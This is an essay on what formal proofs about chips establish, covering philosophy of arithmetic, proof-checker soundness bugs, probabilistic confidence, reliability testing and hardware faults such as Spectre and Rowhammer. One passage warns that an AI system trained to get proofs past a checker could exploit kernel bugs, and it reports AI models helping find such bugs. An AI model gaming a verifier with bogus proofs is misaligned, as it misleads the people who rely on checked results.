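John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that the laws of arithmetic are generalisations from what people have observed, for instance that they can separate three pebbles into a group of two and a single one. W. V. Quine argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that beliefs are tested against experience together rather than one at a time. When an observation conflicts with them, people have to revise at least one belief, and in principle it could be any of them, including a law of logic.

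The physicist Matthew Leifer defends a version of this view in *Mathematics Is Physics* (2015). He argues that the laws of informal logic feel self-evident because they are true of our universe, so creatures that accepted them survived better. In a different universe, he thinks, 12 + 1 = 13 could be false in at least one of its senses. Leifer considers the natural objection that it is unclear what physical fact could make Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) true or false. For numbers small enough to check, an empiricist can point to what a working search would print. Such a fact is much harder to find for numbers too large for a physical search.

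For Mill and Quine, running a verified chip tests the theorem and the correspondence assumption together, so a wrong sum could in principle count against arithmetic. Chow's comparison with magnetic monopoles fits their view best, but even on that view it understates the support for the theorem. Physicists have searched for monopoles without finding any, but Paul Dirac showed in 1931 that quantum mechanics allows them, and finding one would leave most of physics intact. A solution to A² = 2B² would contradict rules that people test whenever they count their change. Because the theorem is proved from those rules, evidence for them also supports it, whereas the claim that monopoles do not exist has no comparable derivation.

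### Ayer's five pairs

A. J. Ayer objected to Mill in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). If someone sees what look like five pairs of objects but counts only nine objects, he may decide that there were never five pairs, that an object disappeared or merged with another, or that he miscounted. He will never decide that two times five is sometimes not ten. Ayer concluded that the equation is true because of what its symbols mean and makes no claim about the objects.

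Deutsch can accept everything in this example, since he thinks no physical event affects whether two times five is ten. He can add that counting is a physical process and that physics helps explain how a count goes wrong.

Arnold could reply that physicists do the same with their own laws, keeping a law but restricting its range. On this view, the law of addition idealises people's experience of things that stay separate, such as soldiers, so it doesn't cover drops of water that merge. This describes the practice fairly, but it brings Arnold close to Ayer, because neither gives up the equation.

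Mill's bolder reply is that when a count disagrees with arithmetic, people blame the count because an enormous number of earlier counts agreed with arithmetic, just as a chemist blames a thermometer that shows 30 degrees in melting ice. Mill also quoted with approval a contemporary's description of a world where a fifth object appears whenever anyone puts two pairs together, so that two and two would make five. But the inhabitants would do better to believe that putting pairs together creates an object. They could then say how many objects had appeared, which requires ordinary arithmetic.

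Quine can explain Ayer's observation without appealing to the meanings of symbols. Nearly every science uses arithmetic, so revising it would force changes everywhere, while admitting a miscount changes almost nothing. He can also point to geometry. For two thousand years, surveyors who measured a triangle's angles and got a sum other than 180 degrees would have blamed their instruments, but since general relativity, physicists have accepted that space near a heavy body is not Euclidean. Ayer would answer that Euclid's theorems are still theorems, and that physicists gave up only the claim that space fits them.

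An engineer who gets a wrong sum should inspect the chip, the choice of model and the proof, whichever of these philosophers she follows. If the chip, model and proof are all sound, Carneiro's copying argument turns the wrong sum into a contradiction in the axioms. Ayer could accept that as a reason to change the axioms, because anyone could find the contradiction on paper.

### Does a theorem explain why a domino stays up?

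In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), Douglas Hofstadter imagines a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. Chains of dominoes carry signals, and the machine tests whether 641 is prime by trying possible divisors one after another. If it finds a divisor, a certain row of dominoes falls. An onlooker points at a domino in that row and asks why it never falls. One answer is that the domino before it never falls, which is true but only moves the question back by one domino. Hofstadter's other answer is that the domino never falls because 641 is prime.

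Any composite number below 676 (26²) has a prime factor smaller than 26. None of the nine primes below 26 divides 641, so 641 is prime. Deutsch uses this example in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) to argue that abstract things such as prime numbers belong in the explanation of physical events.

One objection is that numbers cannot push dominoes, since each fall has a mechanical cause. A list of every fall in the run would explain why the domino stayed up this time. But it would not show that the domino would also have stayed up if the others had been spaced differently, or that it would have fallen if the machine had been set up for 642. The fact that 641 is prime, together with the machine's design, explains both.

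The theorem that 641 is prime explains why the domino stayed up only if the network carries out its program, though, and the theorem can be used to predict what the domino will do only under the same condition. If somebody had glued the domino to the table, it would have stayed up for 642 as well, and the primality of 641 would not have explained why. Someone who agrees with Ayer can also use the theorem to explain the domino, because the explanation does not require numbers to be physical or to cause anything.

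### The checking run as a measurement

An onlooker who didn't know whether 641 is prime could find out by watching the domino. Similarly, a person who runs a proof assistant reads the state of a physical object to learn whether a derivation exists.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that relying on computer output in proofs had changed mathematics. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more cases than anyone could by hand. According to Tymoczko, mathematicians accepted that part of the proof as the result of a well-run experiment, so they knew the theorem partly through experience. He imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so completely that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better evidence that computers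 are reliable.

Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that a belief based on a computer proof can still be a priori, meaning that its justification does not depend on sense experience. Someone who works through a long proof relies on her memory of the early steps, and is entitled to do so without first testing it. Burge held that people are also entitled to accept what an intelligible source presents as true, unless they have a reason to doubt it. On this view, seeing the printout gives them access to the claim but is not part of their justification for it.

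Tymoczko and Burge classify the belief differently, but both treat it as fallible, and on either account learning that the machine is faulty should weaken it. The error rate of checkers is what matters for a verified chip.

Computers that check proofs can go wrong at random. Hales (2014), in *Developments in Formal Proofs*, notes that alpha particles cause a steady stream of memory errors, at a rate that depends partly on the computer's height above sea level. Carneiro adds that a longer run gives cosmic rays and hardware faults more time to interfere. His checker verifies a library of more than 34,000 proofs in about a fifth of a second, while other proof assistants can need over an hour for their standard libraries. He admits that the comparison is unfair and that the risk is usually negligible. Repeating the run protects well against random errors.

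Rerunning a check does not protect against a bug, which will produce the same wrong answer every time. But Hales thought there were good reasons to believe that the kernel of HOL Light has no bugs. By his count it has about 400 lines, and many experts have read them. Researchers have also proved the kernel correct using HOL Light itself, with the extra axiom that Gödel's theorem makes necessary. Hales warns that this risks self-justification, because a checker that accepts false proofs might also accept a false proof that it is sound. He considers the danger minimal now that other researchers have translated the proof and checked it in two related systems, HOL Zero and HOL4.

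### Faults in proof checkers in 2026

*The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines a soundness bug as a kernel bug that lets someone prove a false statement. Anyone who can prove the statement False can prove anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction. In the month from 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for five separate ways to prove False.

Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), it worked only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, and it did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking dishonest proofs.

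Ramana Kumar's discovery a few days later was more serious, because it also worked against comparator. Kumar used it to produce a refutation of the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by 1 when odd.) The refutation was false, but Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, two unrelated bugs were involved. Lean's kernel never inspected a certain expression, and the old nanoda wrongly accepted the expression used there. The notes for version 4.32.2 of Lean (2026) advise anyone who may receive malicious proofs to update both programs.

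Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the other three, which OpenAI's internal models had helped find. One came from how the kernel stored answers. A kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition, and Lean's test sometimes misses an equality. It might accept that a equals b and that b equals c, but not that a equals c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, so its answer about a and c depended on what it had already tested. An OpenAI agent built two different proofs of False from this. Another route, on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory, made a 32-bit counter overflow, the same kind of failure as in the 8-bit search.

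Independent kernels caught some of these faults but not others. According to the notes for version 4.33.1 of Lean (2026), nanoda rejected both proofs based on the stored answers, and it was not exposed to the counter fault because it doesn't run on Lean's runtime software. But nanoda accepted a false proof that exploited Selsam's third bug, an error in how the kernel recognises propositions. The developers believe that another kernel, lean4lean, does not have that error, but Lean (2026) lists it as written in Lean, so it may share faults in the runtime. Two checkers are therefore independent only in the parts they do not share. If each accepted a bad proof one time in a thousand, and their errors were independent, both would accept it one time in a million, but this calculation does not apply to a proof designed to fool both.

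Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines that Lean 4.33.1 marked as a correct proof of that theorem because of a fault outside the kernel, in a function that extracts part of a string. The release notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026) describe a mismatch between the function's model and its behaviour at run time. Lean lets a proof use the result of compiled code without a kernel check, and such a proof depends on the compiled code doing what the definition requires. Here the code did not, so the correspondence assumption failed inside the proof assistant.

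Careful users of compiled code treat it as experimenters treat an instrument. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) lists everything its large computation relies on, including two compilers and an arithmetic library. Lean loads the compiled checkers from a separate library, and a copy left over from an earlier build could give false results. In the project's test with a toy checker, Lean accepted a proof of False because the library was outdated. The project also reran about one per cent of the real computation's batches with Lean's interpreter, which does not use the checkers' library, and it provides a second proof in which the kernel performs every check.

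When Schmalz (2012) asked on Isabelle's mailing list about soundness bugs, Paulson replied that he had never seen one spoil a piece of work, but had seen unrealistic models and incorrect axioms spoil many. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson's Machine Logic post on the Collatz affair, acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. The record still looks good for honest users, because the three bugs that Selsam reported need deliberately constructed input and would not affect someone checking her own ordinary code. It is less reassuring for anyone who accepts unread proofs from an AI system trained to get proofs past a checker, because such a system could find a bug without anybody intending it to.

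Proving the kernel correct would help, but *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that "the kernel never accepts a false proof" is itself a claim about a program. Somebody has to check the proof of that claim too, preferably with a different program.

### Empirical evidence for a mathematical claim

Knowing a theorem by experiment does not make it an experimental claim, though Tymoczko's argument can suggest that it does. Saul Kripke had already explained why in lectures in 1970. Suppose a computer reports that a large number is prime and nobody has done the calculation by hand. Anyone who believes the report relies on the laws of physics and the construction of the machine, so their evidence is empirical. But the number could not have failed to be prime, and someone else could show by calculation alone that it is prime.

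The Collatz affair illustrates the same distinction. For a short time, anyone who trusted both checkers had empirical evidence that some number never reaches 1. The evidence was misleading, and it disappeared when people found the bugs. Fixing them changed which texts the kernel accepts, but it could not change what happens to any number under the halving and tripling rule.

The theorem that a model of a 64-bit adder adds correctly is about functions on binary digits, even if an engineer believes it only because a screen displayed the word "accepted". If the checker was faulty, the theorem may still be true, and she can run another checker or work through the proof by hand. Neither check would show whether the factory built the adder properly.

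## How much a proof should raise confidence in a device

Suppose an engineer is unsure whether an adder's design is correct and whether the factory builds chips that follow it. A kernel then accepts a proof that the design adds correctly. Probability theory is the obvious tool for working out how much more confident she should be in the chip, but in its standard form it implies that she should be no more confident than before.

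### Theorems with probability 1

The standard axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1, and people who apply them to mathematics usually treat theorems the same way. If a theorem T has probability 1 from the start, then for any claim B about the chip,

P(B given T) = P(B and T) / P(T) = P(B).

So learning T never changes the probability of B. This is the puzzle about necessary truths that Fetzer's premises could not settle, and it applies to much more than chips. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. The probability axioms make a claim at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, but someone who hasn't calculated the digit shouldn't be that sure.

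The usual defence of the probability axioms is that anyone who violates them will accept bets she is certain to lose. For example, someone who gives T a probability of only 0.7 will accept a bet against it at suitable odds, even though T is true in every possible state of the world.

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied in 1967 that this is too much to ask of a real person. She can see that the bet is a sure loss only if she knows that T is a theorem. On his proposal, she doesn't have to be certain of a logical truth until she knows that it is one. Until she has a proof, she can reasonably give T a probability of 0.7. But his proposal includes no reason to prefer 0.7 to 0.2.

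Daniel Garber (1983) approached the problem through the history of science in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity on the grounds that it explained a slow shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the shift for more than half a century, so its probability was already 1 and, by the calculation above, it could not make the theory more probable. Garber answers that Einstein's new evidence was the discovery that his theory implied the shift.

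To allow for such discoveries, Garber gives up the idea of a single language that can express all of science. He compares his method to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter to the problem. One of them can be "h entails e", where h is the theory and e the old evidence. The calculator treats this sentence as a single unit with no internal structure, so its probability can be less than 1 without breaking any axiom. Garber adds a condition to preserve some of its meaning:

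P(h and e and "h entails e") = P(h and "h entails e").

If h is true and entails e, then e is true. In one numerical example, a scientist is certain of e. She gives h a probability of 0.4, "h entails e" a probability of 0.4, and both being true a probability of 0.3. When she learns that h entails e, the probability of h rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

An engineer can use the same method by entering T as a single sentence, as long as she doesn't also give each input digit its own sentence. Garber still requires certainty about any sentence that a truth table for the small language would show to be true. With a sentence for each digit, the theorem about a 64-bit adder could be written as such a sentence, with 128 input digits and a table of 2^128 rows, and she would have to be certain of it before anyone proved it. Her uncertainty therefore depends on how coarsely she describes the adder, which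 is a weakness of Garber's approach.

Philosophers still disagree about whether the approach works in Einstein's case. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), argues that no approach of this kind can solve the problem of old evidence, and that the classical theory already has a solution. The disagreement matters less for a chip, because the sums it will do tomorrow are not old evidence. The engineer only needs to be able to give a theorem a probability below 1 and revise that probability when she sees a proof.

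Garrabrant and colleagues go further than Hacking and Garber by asking which probabilities a limited reasoner should have before the proof. They imagine a reasoner who sets a price each day for shares in every sentence of a formal language, and who will buy or sell at that price. A share pays one dollar if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 0.7. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process proves one theorem after another. Roughly, the prices are acceptable if no trader using an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

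Suppose a program only ever outputs even numbers, but the reasoner keeps pricing "the next output is even" at 50 cents. A trader who spots the pattern can buy every such share and collect a dollar each time the deductive process confirms that an output is even. To avoid these losses, the reasoner has to learn the pattern, often long before anyone could run the program far enough to check a particular output. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the reasoner learns to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to each claim that such a digit is a 7.

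Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets this standard, though they call it "ultimately impractical". It makes good predictions only in the long run, and they have no useful bound on how long that is. Nobody can use it to calculate the probability that a particular adder design is correct. They also discuss an older and more practical principle, that without better information a reasoner should base the probability of a claim on how often similar claims are true. If seven in ten of a team's designs have been correct at this stage, 0.7 is a sensible probability for the next one.

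### The size of the gain

Let T be the theorem that the design adds correctly, and let S be the correspondence assumption, here that every gate in the chip will behave as modelled for the next year. Let B be the claim that the chip will give no wrong sum in that year. For simplicity, assume that the chip's work will be varied enough to expose any mistake in the design.

If S and T are both true, B is true. If the chip follows its model but the design is wrong, B is false. If S is false, some gate will misbehave at some point, which may or may not spoil a sum. Let r be the chance that it doesn't, and assume that r is the same whether or not the design is correct. If S and T are independent, the three cases together give

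P(B) = P(S)P(T) + (1 − P(S))r.

A proof raises P(T) almost to 1 (not quite, since the checker may have a bug). The second term stays the same, so P(B) rises by almost

P(S)(1 − P(T)).

The gain is therefore the probability that the chip follows its model multiplied by the doubt that the proof removes.

This example uses the illustrative figures P(T) = 0.7 and r = 0.5. If the engineer trusts the factory and sets P(S) at 0.99, the proof raises her confidence in the chip from 0.698 (0.693 + 0.005) to 0.995. The chance of a wrong sum falls from about 30 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If she distrusts the factory and sets P(S) at 0.3, the proof raises her confidence only from 0.56 to 0.65.

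If P(S) is zero, the gain is zero, and to that extent the claim that proofs are not about machines is true. The gain is also zero for someone who was already certain of T. An engineer who has worked through the eight cases and the induction for the simple adder will learn little when a kernel accepts the same argument, but much more from a proof about a complicated design that she doubted.

Evidence about the factory also raises confidence in the chip more for someone who has a proof, because knowing that a chip follows its design is more useful if the design is known to be right. Suppose an inspection raises P(S) from 0.3 to 0.99. Confidence in the chip then rises from 0.56 to 0.698 without the proof, a gain of about 0.14, and from 0.65 to 0.995 with it, a gain of about 0.35.

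The assumption that every design mistake shows up within a year overstates how much a proof raises the probability of B. If a 64-bit adder is wrong for only one of its 2^128 pairs of inputs, a chip doing ordinary work will almost certainly never meet that pair, so a proof that rules out the mistake hardly changes the probability of B. The proof matters far more if an attacker chooses the inputs, because an attacker will look for the bad pair.

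### When the design and the chip are not independent

S and T may be linked. A careful company is more likely both to design its adders correctly and to build chips that follow the design, so learning that the design is correct is also some evidence about the chips. The engineer's confidence after the proof is then

P(S given T) + (1 − P(S given T))r.

The link could also run the other way, for instance if the most accurate models are the most complicated and so the most likely to contain mistakes. But as long as the other assumptions hold, no link of either kind can turn the truth of T into evidence against the chip. The difference between the probability of B if T is true and its probability if T is false works out as

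P(S given T)(1 − r) + P(S given not-T)r,

and neither term can be negative.

In practice, though, an engineer learns not only that T is true but also that a particular team proved it about a particular model. If she had assumed that the model included the processor's caches, and she reads in the proof's documentation that it leaves them out, P(S) may fall a long way. With the figures above, a fall from 0.99 to 0.3 would lower her confidence in the chip from 0.698 before the proof to 0.65 after it, even though she would now be certain of the theorem. This is a good reason to publish lists of assumptions like seL4's.

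### What testing can establish

An engineer who is unsure about both the design and the factory could also run the chip and count its failures. Suppose the chip fails with the same small probability p in each hour, independently of every other hour. Its chance of running for n hours without failing is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), which drops to 5 per cent when np is about 3. So n hours without a failure rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate above about 3/n. To show with that confidence that the chip fails less than once in a billion hours, the engineer would have to run it for about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

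In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion, or about one failure in ten billion hours. At that rate, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once they would still wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten copies.

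They also examined two ways to reduce the testing needed. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers removed one bug, and on less than 0.1 per cent after they removed six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the standard for the ten-hour flight after they removed 23. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take hundreds of thousands of years.

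Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version failed once in a million runs, and the failures were independent, two would fail together in about three runs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, enough to reject it at the 99 per cent level. Better programs might fail more independently, but nobody could confirm it. Butler and Finelli point out that if two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

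Testing is more practical for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can try an input every tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's method gives an expected test time of 16 days. They set this case aside because flight computers handle ten or more inputs a second.

They concluded that at very high levels of reliability no experiment can tell engineers whether to rely on voting or on formal verification. Anyone who chooses proof therefore needs a reason other than failure counts from the finished system, and the formula for P(B) suggests one. Testing the whole device tests S and T together, but it covers too few inputs to provide much evidence about T. Once T is proved, the tests have to support only S, and much of the evidence for S can come from other machines. A flight-control program may run on a few hundred computers, but the processor inside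 them may be in millions of products, and each of those products tests it. A million processors accumulate three billion hours of operation in 125 days. This helps only if users would notice and report a fault, and if their programs use the processor in similar ways.

### The probability that a program is perfect

Proof also lets us ask how likely it is that a program will never fail, however long it runs, as well as how often it fails. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) ask this question in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, and call a program that will never fail "perfect". A program with a valid proof may still be imperfect, because its specification may be wrong, but a proof is among the best evidence of perfection.

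Their work grew out of the safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its reactor has two protection systems, and either can shut it down. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody wanted to claim that it had no faults. It was required to fail no more than once in every thousand times the reactor needed to be shut down. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that someone might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

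Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary programs gives too low a figure, since both tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by asking about the backup's perfection. Let f be the probability that the main system fails when it is needed, and let q be the probability that the backup is imperfect. The reactor stays on when it should shut down only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect backup, namely that it fails every time the main system does. Even so, the probability that both fail is at most

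f × q.

Multiplying is valid here because the backup either has a fault or does not, and for someone who knows f and q, a failure of the main system today is no evidence of which.

Nobody does know f and q exactly, and assessors' estimates of them can be linked. If the main system fails in testing, an assessor may begin to wonder whether the designers of both systems misunderstood what the reactor needs. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for mistakes that would defeat both systems at once. They suggest 10^-5 for C, 10^-3 for f and 10^-2 for q, which gives

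10^-5 + (10^-3 × 10^-2) = 2 × 10^-5,

or one failure in 50,000 demands. Testing can support the figure for f, because they think that random tests can establish failure rates down to about 10^-4 per demand.

With these numbers, further verification soon brings little benefit. Reducing q a hundredfold, to 10^-4, would lower the total only to about 1.01 × 10^-5, because C would be unchanged. Littlewood and Rushby give an example of the kind of mistake that C has to cover. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier, but that computer could not send its commands to the pumps. Another unit monitored the fuel separately, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers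 had failed. The rule for judging a computer's health was wrong, so a proof that the software followed the rule would not have kept the engines running.

The figure for q is much less well supported than the figure for f. Littlewood and Rushby think values between 10^-2 and 10^-4 are credible for carefully verified software, but they admit that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. Their 10^-2 is a deliberately cautious judgement, not based on counting verified programs that later failed.

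Even a rough probability of perfection supports long-range predictions that testing alone cannot. Suppose that someone begins by treating every hourly failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then watches a program run for n hours without failing. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it will run for another m hours without failing is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

The chance of no failure is only about one half over a period as long as the test, and about one in eleven over a period ten times as long. If she instead has good reason to give perfection a probability of 0.99, the chance of no failure is at least 0.99 over any period, even a billion hours. Each hour without a failure also makes perfection a little more probable, since an imperfect program might have failed by then.

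Littlewood and Rushby leave hardware failures out of this calculation, on the grounds that engineers understand them better and that they contribute less than design faults. But a chip, unlike the program it runs, can wear out, so the engineer has to multiply her 0.99 by the probability that the chip will keep behaving as modelled, which is close to zero over a billion hours.

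## How often real machines depart from the models used in proofs

Engineers can now make a realistic estimate of P(S), the probability that a chip behaves as modelled, using measurements from companies that run very large numbers of chips. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues reported in *Cores that don't count* (2021) that Google was finding a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines. A core is one of a chip's processing units, and a mercurial core occasionally gives a wrong result while otherwise appearing to work.

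Engineers at Facebook (now Meta) described one such core in the same year. Files were going missing from a database, and the engineers found that the core calculated 1.1^53 as 0 instead of about 156, although it calculated 1.1^52 correctly. The software used the result as the size of a file and skipped any file whose size was 0.

Meta (2025) uses the term "silent data corruption" for hardware errors in calculation that leave no detectable trace, so that programs go on to use the wrong result. This can happen even when the program is correct, so a proof of its correctness offers no protection.

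### Defective chips in data centres

The most detailed figures come from Google. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 5,000 chips per million have a manufacturing defect that the factory's tests missed, while the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 chips per million corrupt data silently. That rate varied from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven computing platforms, and the newer platforms were not clearly better, although manufacturers test them more. The true rates are probably higher, because Google counts a chip only after finding a program that makes it go wrong.

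If manufacturing defects are the only worry, 0.995 is a reasonable rough starting value of P(S) for a chip of this kind. That is high enough to make a proof about a doubtful design well worth having.

Data-centre processors are far too unreliable for an aircraft's flight controls. The median defective processor in Google's tests gave about 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 51 days. A data centre with 10,000 chips would contain about ten that corrupt data silently, and if all ten failed at the median rate, together they would give a wrong output roughly every five days. Averaged over all 10,000 chips, the rate is about 8 × 10^-7 wrong outputs per chip per hour, some 8,000 times the failure rate that Butler and Finelli considered acceptable for a flight computer. Designers of safety-critical systems often run the same calculation on two or three chips and compare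 the results. This should work better against manufacturing defects than against software bugs, because two chips are unlikely to have the same defect in the same place.

Testing chips before use catches only a minority of defects. On one of Google's common server platforms, a few days of tests before the machines were put to work found 12 per cent of the defective machines. Later tests found another 29 per cent. Google found 49 per cent by investigating crashes and other suspicious events, and checks inside important software caught the remaining 10 per cent. Meta (2022) reported that tests running alongside live work could find 70 per cent of its corruptions within 15 days, but the other 30 per cent showed up only in tests on machines that were out of service.

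A defect may escape testing because it affects only certain data. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective graphics processors that ByteDance had been using to train language models. Standard test programs missed more than 60 per cent of defective devices, and processors that passed general stress tests often failed on particular training data. As with the 64-bit adder, nobody can test every input. ByteDance now diagnoses a suspect processor by rerunning the exact calculation that went wrong, with the same data.

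Processors that pass a test can also develop faults later. Zheng and colleagues found that faults often appear as processors age. Mitra and colleagues saw chips become faulty after passing their tests, though usually too early for ordinary ageing to be the cause.

In these records, engineers could not always find the fault in a chip they blamed. Google returns fewer than one in ten of the chips it considers defective to their manufacturers, choosing those that seem most worth investigating. In 36 per cent of those cases the manufacturer could not reproduce any failure, so blaming the hardware was reasonable but unconfirmed. Some of the returned chips may have been sound, since it can be hard to tell which of several connected chips is at fault, and others may have had design errors.

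### Rowhammer and Spectre

A chip can also depart from the model even if it passes every test and has no defect that its makers would recognise. In Rowhammer, for example, a program changes bits in memory that it never writes to and may not have permission to write to. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks away, so the chip restores, or refreshes, it about 15 times a second. Reading one row of cells slightly disturbs the rows on either side. If a program reads the same row more than a hundred thousand times between refreshes, it can disturb a neighbouring cell enough to change its bit. Yoongu Kim and colleagues produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested for a 2014 paper.

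Murray and van Oorschot (2018) point out in *BP* that Rowhammer violates an implicit assumption of formal memory models, that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. On a real machine with a verified operating system, one program might therefore use Rowhammer to change memory that the system's proof appears to protect, although this would not refute any theorem about the models.

Spectre, which became public in January 2018, exploits a deliberate feature of processors. To avoid wasting time waiting for data from memory, a processor guesses what the program will do next and starts doing it. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of a short piece of code that checks whether a number i is less than the length of an array and, if so, copies item i of the array into a variable r. In a model that has a cache but no guessing, someone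 could prove that this code changes only the parts of the cache that can hold i, r and the array.

Suppose the array has 16 items, the check has succeeded many times in a row, and an attacker now supplies i = 1,000. The processor may predict that the check will succeed again and fetch whatever is stored 1,000 places along. When the check fails, the processor discards the value, so r is unchanged, as the program requires. But a copy of the fetched data remains in the cache. In a full attack, the discarded instructions also use the secret value to choose a second location to fetch. Another program can then time its own reads to find out which location is in the cache, and so work out the secret.

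All the program's results are correct, so the processor still matches a model of registers and memory contents. A proof that the program calculates the right answer is as good as before, but a proof that it keeps secrets is less reliable if the model omits either the processor's guessing or the attacker's ability to measure time. The match between a device and its model therefore has to be judged separately for each theorem.

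Liang (2025) notes in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* that nearly every modern processor from the major manufacturers was vulnerable to Spectre or to Meltdown, a related attack. Processors had been executing instructions speculatively since the 1990s, but ordinary use exposes only faults that users notice, and users had no reason to examine what was left in the cache.

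Caches can also let an untrusted program interfere with a kernel despite a proof that it cannot. On some ARM processors, a program can reach one memory location through two addresses, one that uses the cache and one that bypasses it. It can then leave a harmless value in the cache and a harmful one in memory. The kernel checks the harmless value, the processor drops the cached copy, and the kernel reads the harmful value when it uses the data. At least one verified hypervisor, a program that lets several operating systems share a machine, had this vulnerability, which its proof did not rule out because it used a model without caches. The hypervisor now has a modified design and a proof that accounts for caches.

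Extending a model after such a discovery can take years. In 2019 seL4's researchers introduced mechanisms called time protection, which divide up or clear the caches and similar hidden parts of the processor so that programs cannot signal to each other through them. Measurements showed that the mechanisms hide most of one program's activity from the others. The proof is unfinished because it depends on showing that the kernel itself uses only certain memory addresses at certain times, and Liang wrote in November 2025 that nobody had yet proved this.

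### Testing a model against processors

Engineers can test a model against real processors to find gaps before attackers do. Anthony Fox and Magnus Myreen wrote a formal model of the ARMv7 instruction set and checked it extensively against the behaviour of several ARM processors. Narges Khakpour and colleagues then used the model to prove that the instructions in one program cannot leak information to another program with separate memory.

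Murray and van Oorschot nevertheless found gaps in the model. ARM's manual leaves some behaviour open so that chip makers can handle rare cases in different ways. Results marked "UNKNOWN" in the manual can differ from one chip to another or from one moment to the next, but the formal model represents all of them by a single fixed constant. Someone could therefore prove that an instruction with an unknown result gives the same result every time, when the result could easily vary on a real chip. A reader has to go through about 7,000 lines of formal definitions to discover this.

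There is no single correct value for the model to match, so testing more chips would not have supplied the missing facts. A better solution is to let the model return any value, so that a theorem has to hold for all of them. Murray and van Oorschot think the existing version probably does no harm to the proof about leaks, since the manual also forbids an unknown value from revealing anything a program could not otherwise learn.

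A model can also omit part of the processor. In November 2012, after three and a half person-years of work, researchers completed a proof that seL4 prevents unwanted flows of information between separate groups of programs. The proof did not cover timing. The researchers warned that it could also miss a channel through registers that the kernel never reads, for example if someone carelessly adapted seL4 to a new processor with extra registers. Within a month of this warning, Anna Lyons found such a channel on the ARMv6 processor for which they had originally verified the kernel.

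The channel was a marker that helps programs share data safely. One ARM instruction reads a memory location and sets the marker. A second instruction writes to the location only if the marker is still set, and reports whether the write succeeded. seL4 did not clear the marker when it switched from one program to the next. A program could in principle send a 1 by setting the marker or a 0 by leaving it clear, and the next program could read the bit by attempting a write.

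The kernel never used the marker, so the model did not include it, and further reasoning about that model could not have exposed the leak. To find out whether the kernel needed to clear anything else, the seL4 researchers tried to prove a similar confidentiality property for Fox and Myreen's model, which does include the marker. A careful reader of that model might have found any remaining items, but the proof gave more confidence that there were none.

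### Chips that contain several computers

seL4's proof explicitly assumes that no device misuses direct memory access, but this assumption is difficult to satisfy. In a talk, Meier, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *seL4 as a CPU Driver*, compared this with the i.MX 8X, a chip whose manual has more than 8,000 pages. seL4 would run on the main processor cores, but the chip also contains other small processors. These run firmware that the manufacturer supplies as binary files, without readable source code, and seL4 has no information about what that firmware might do to memory.

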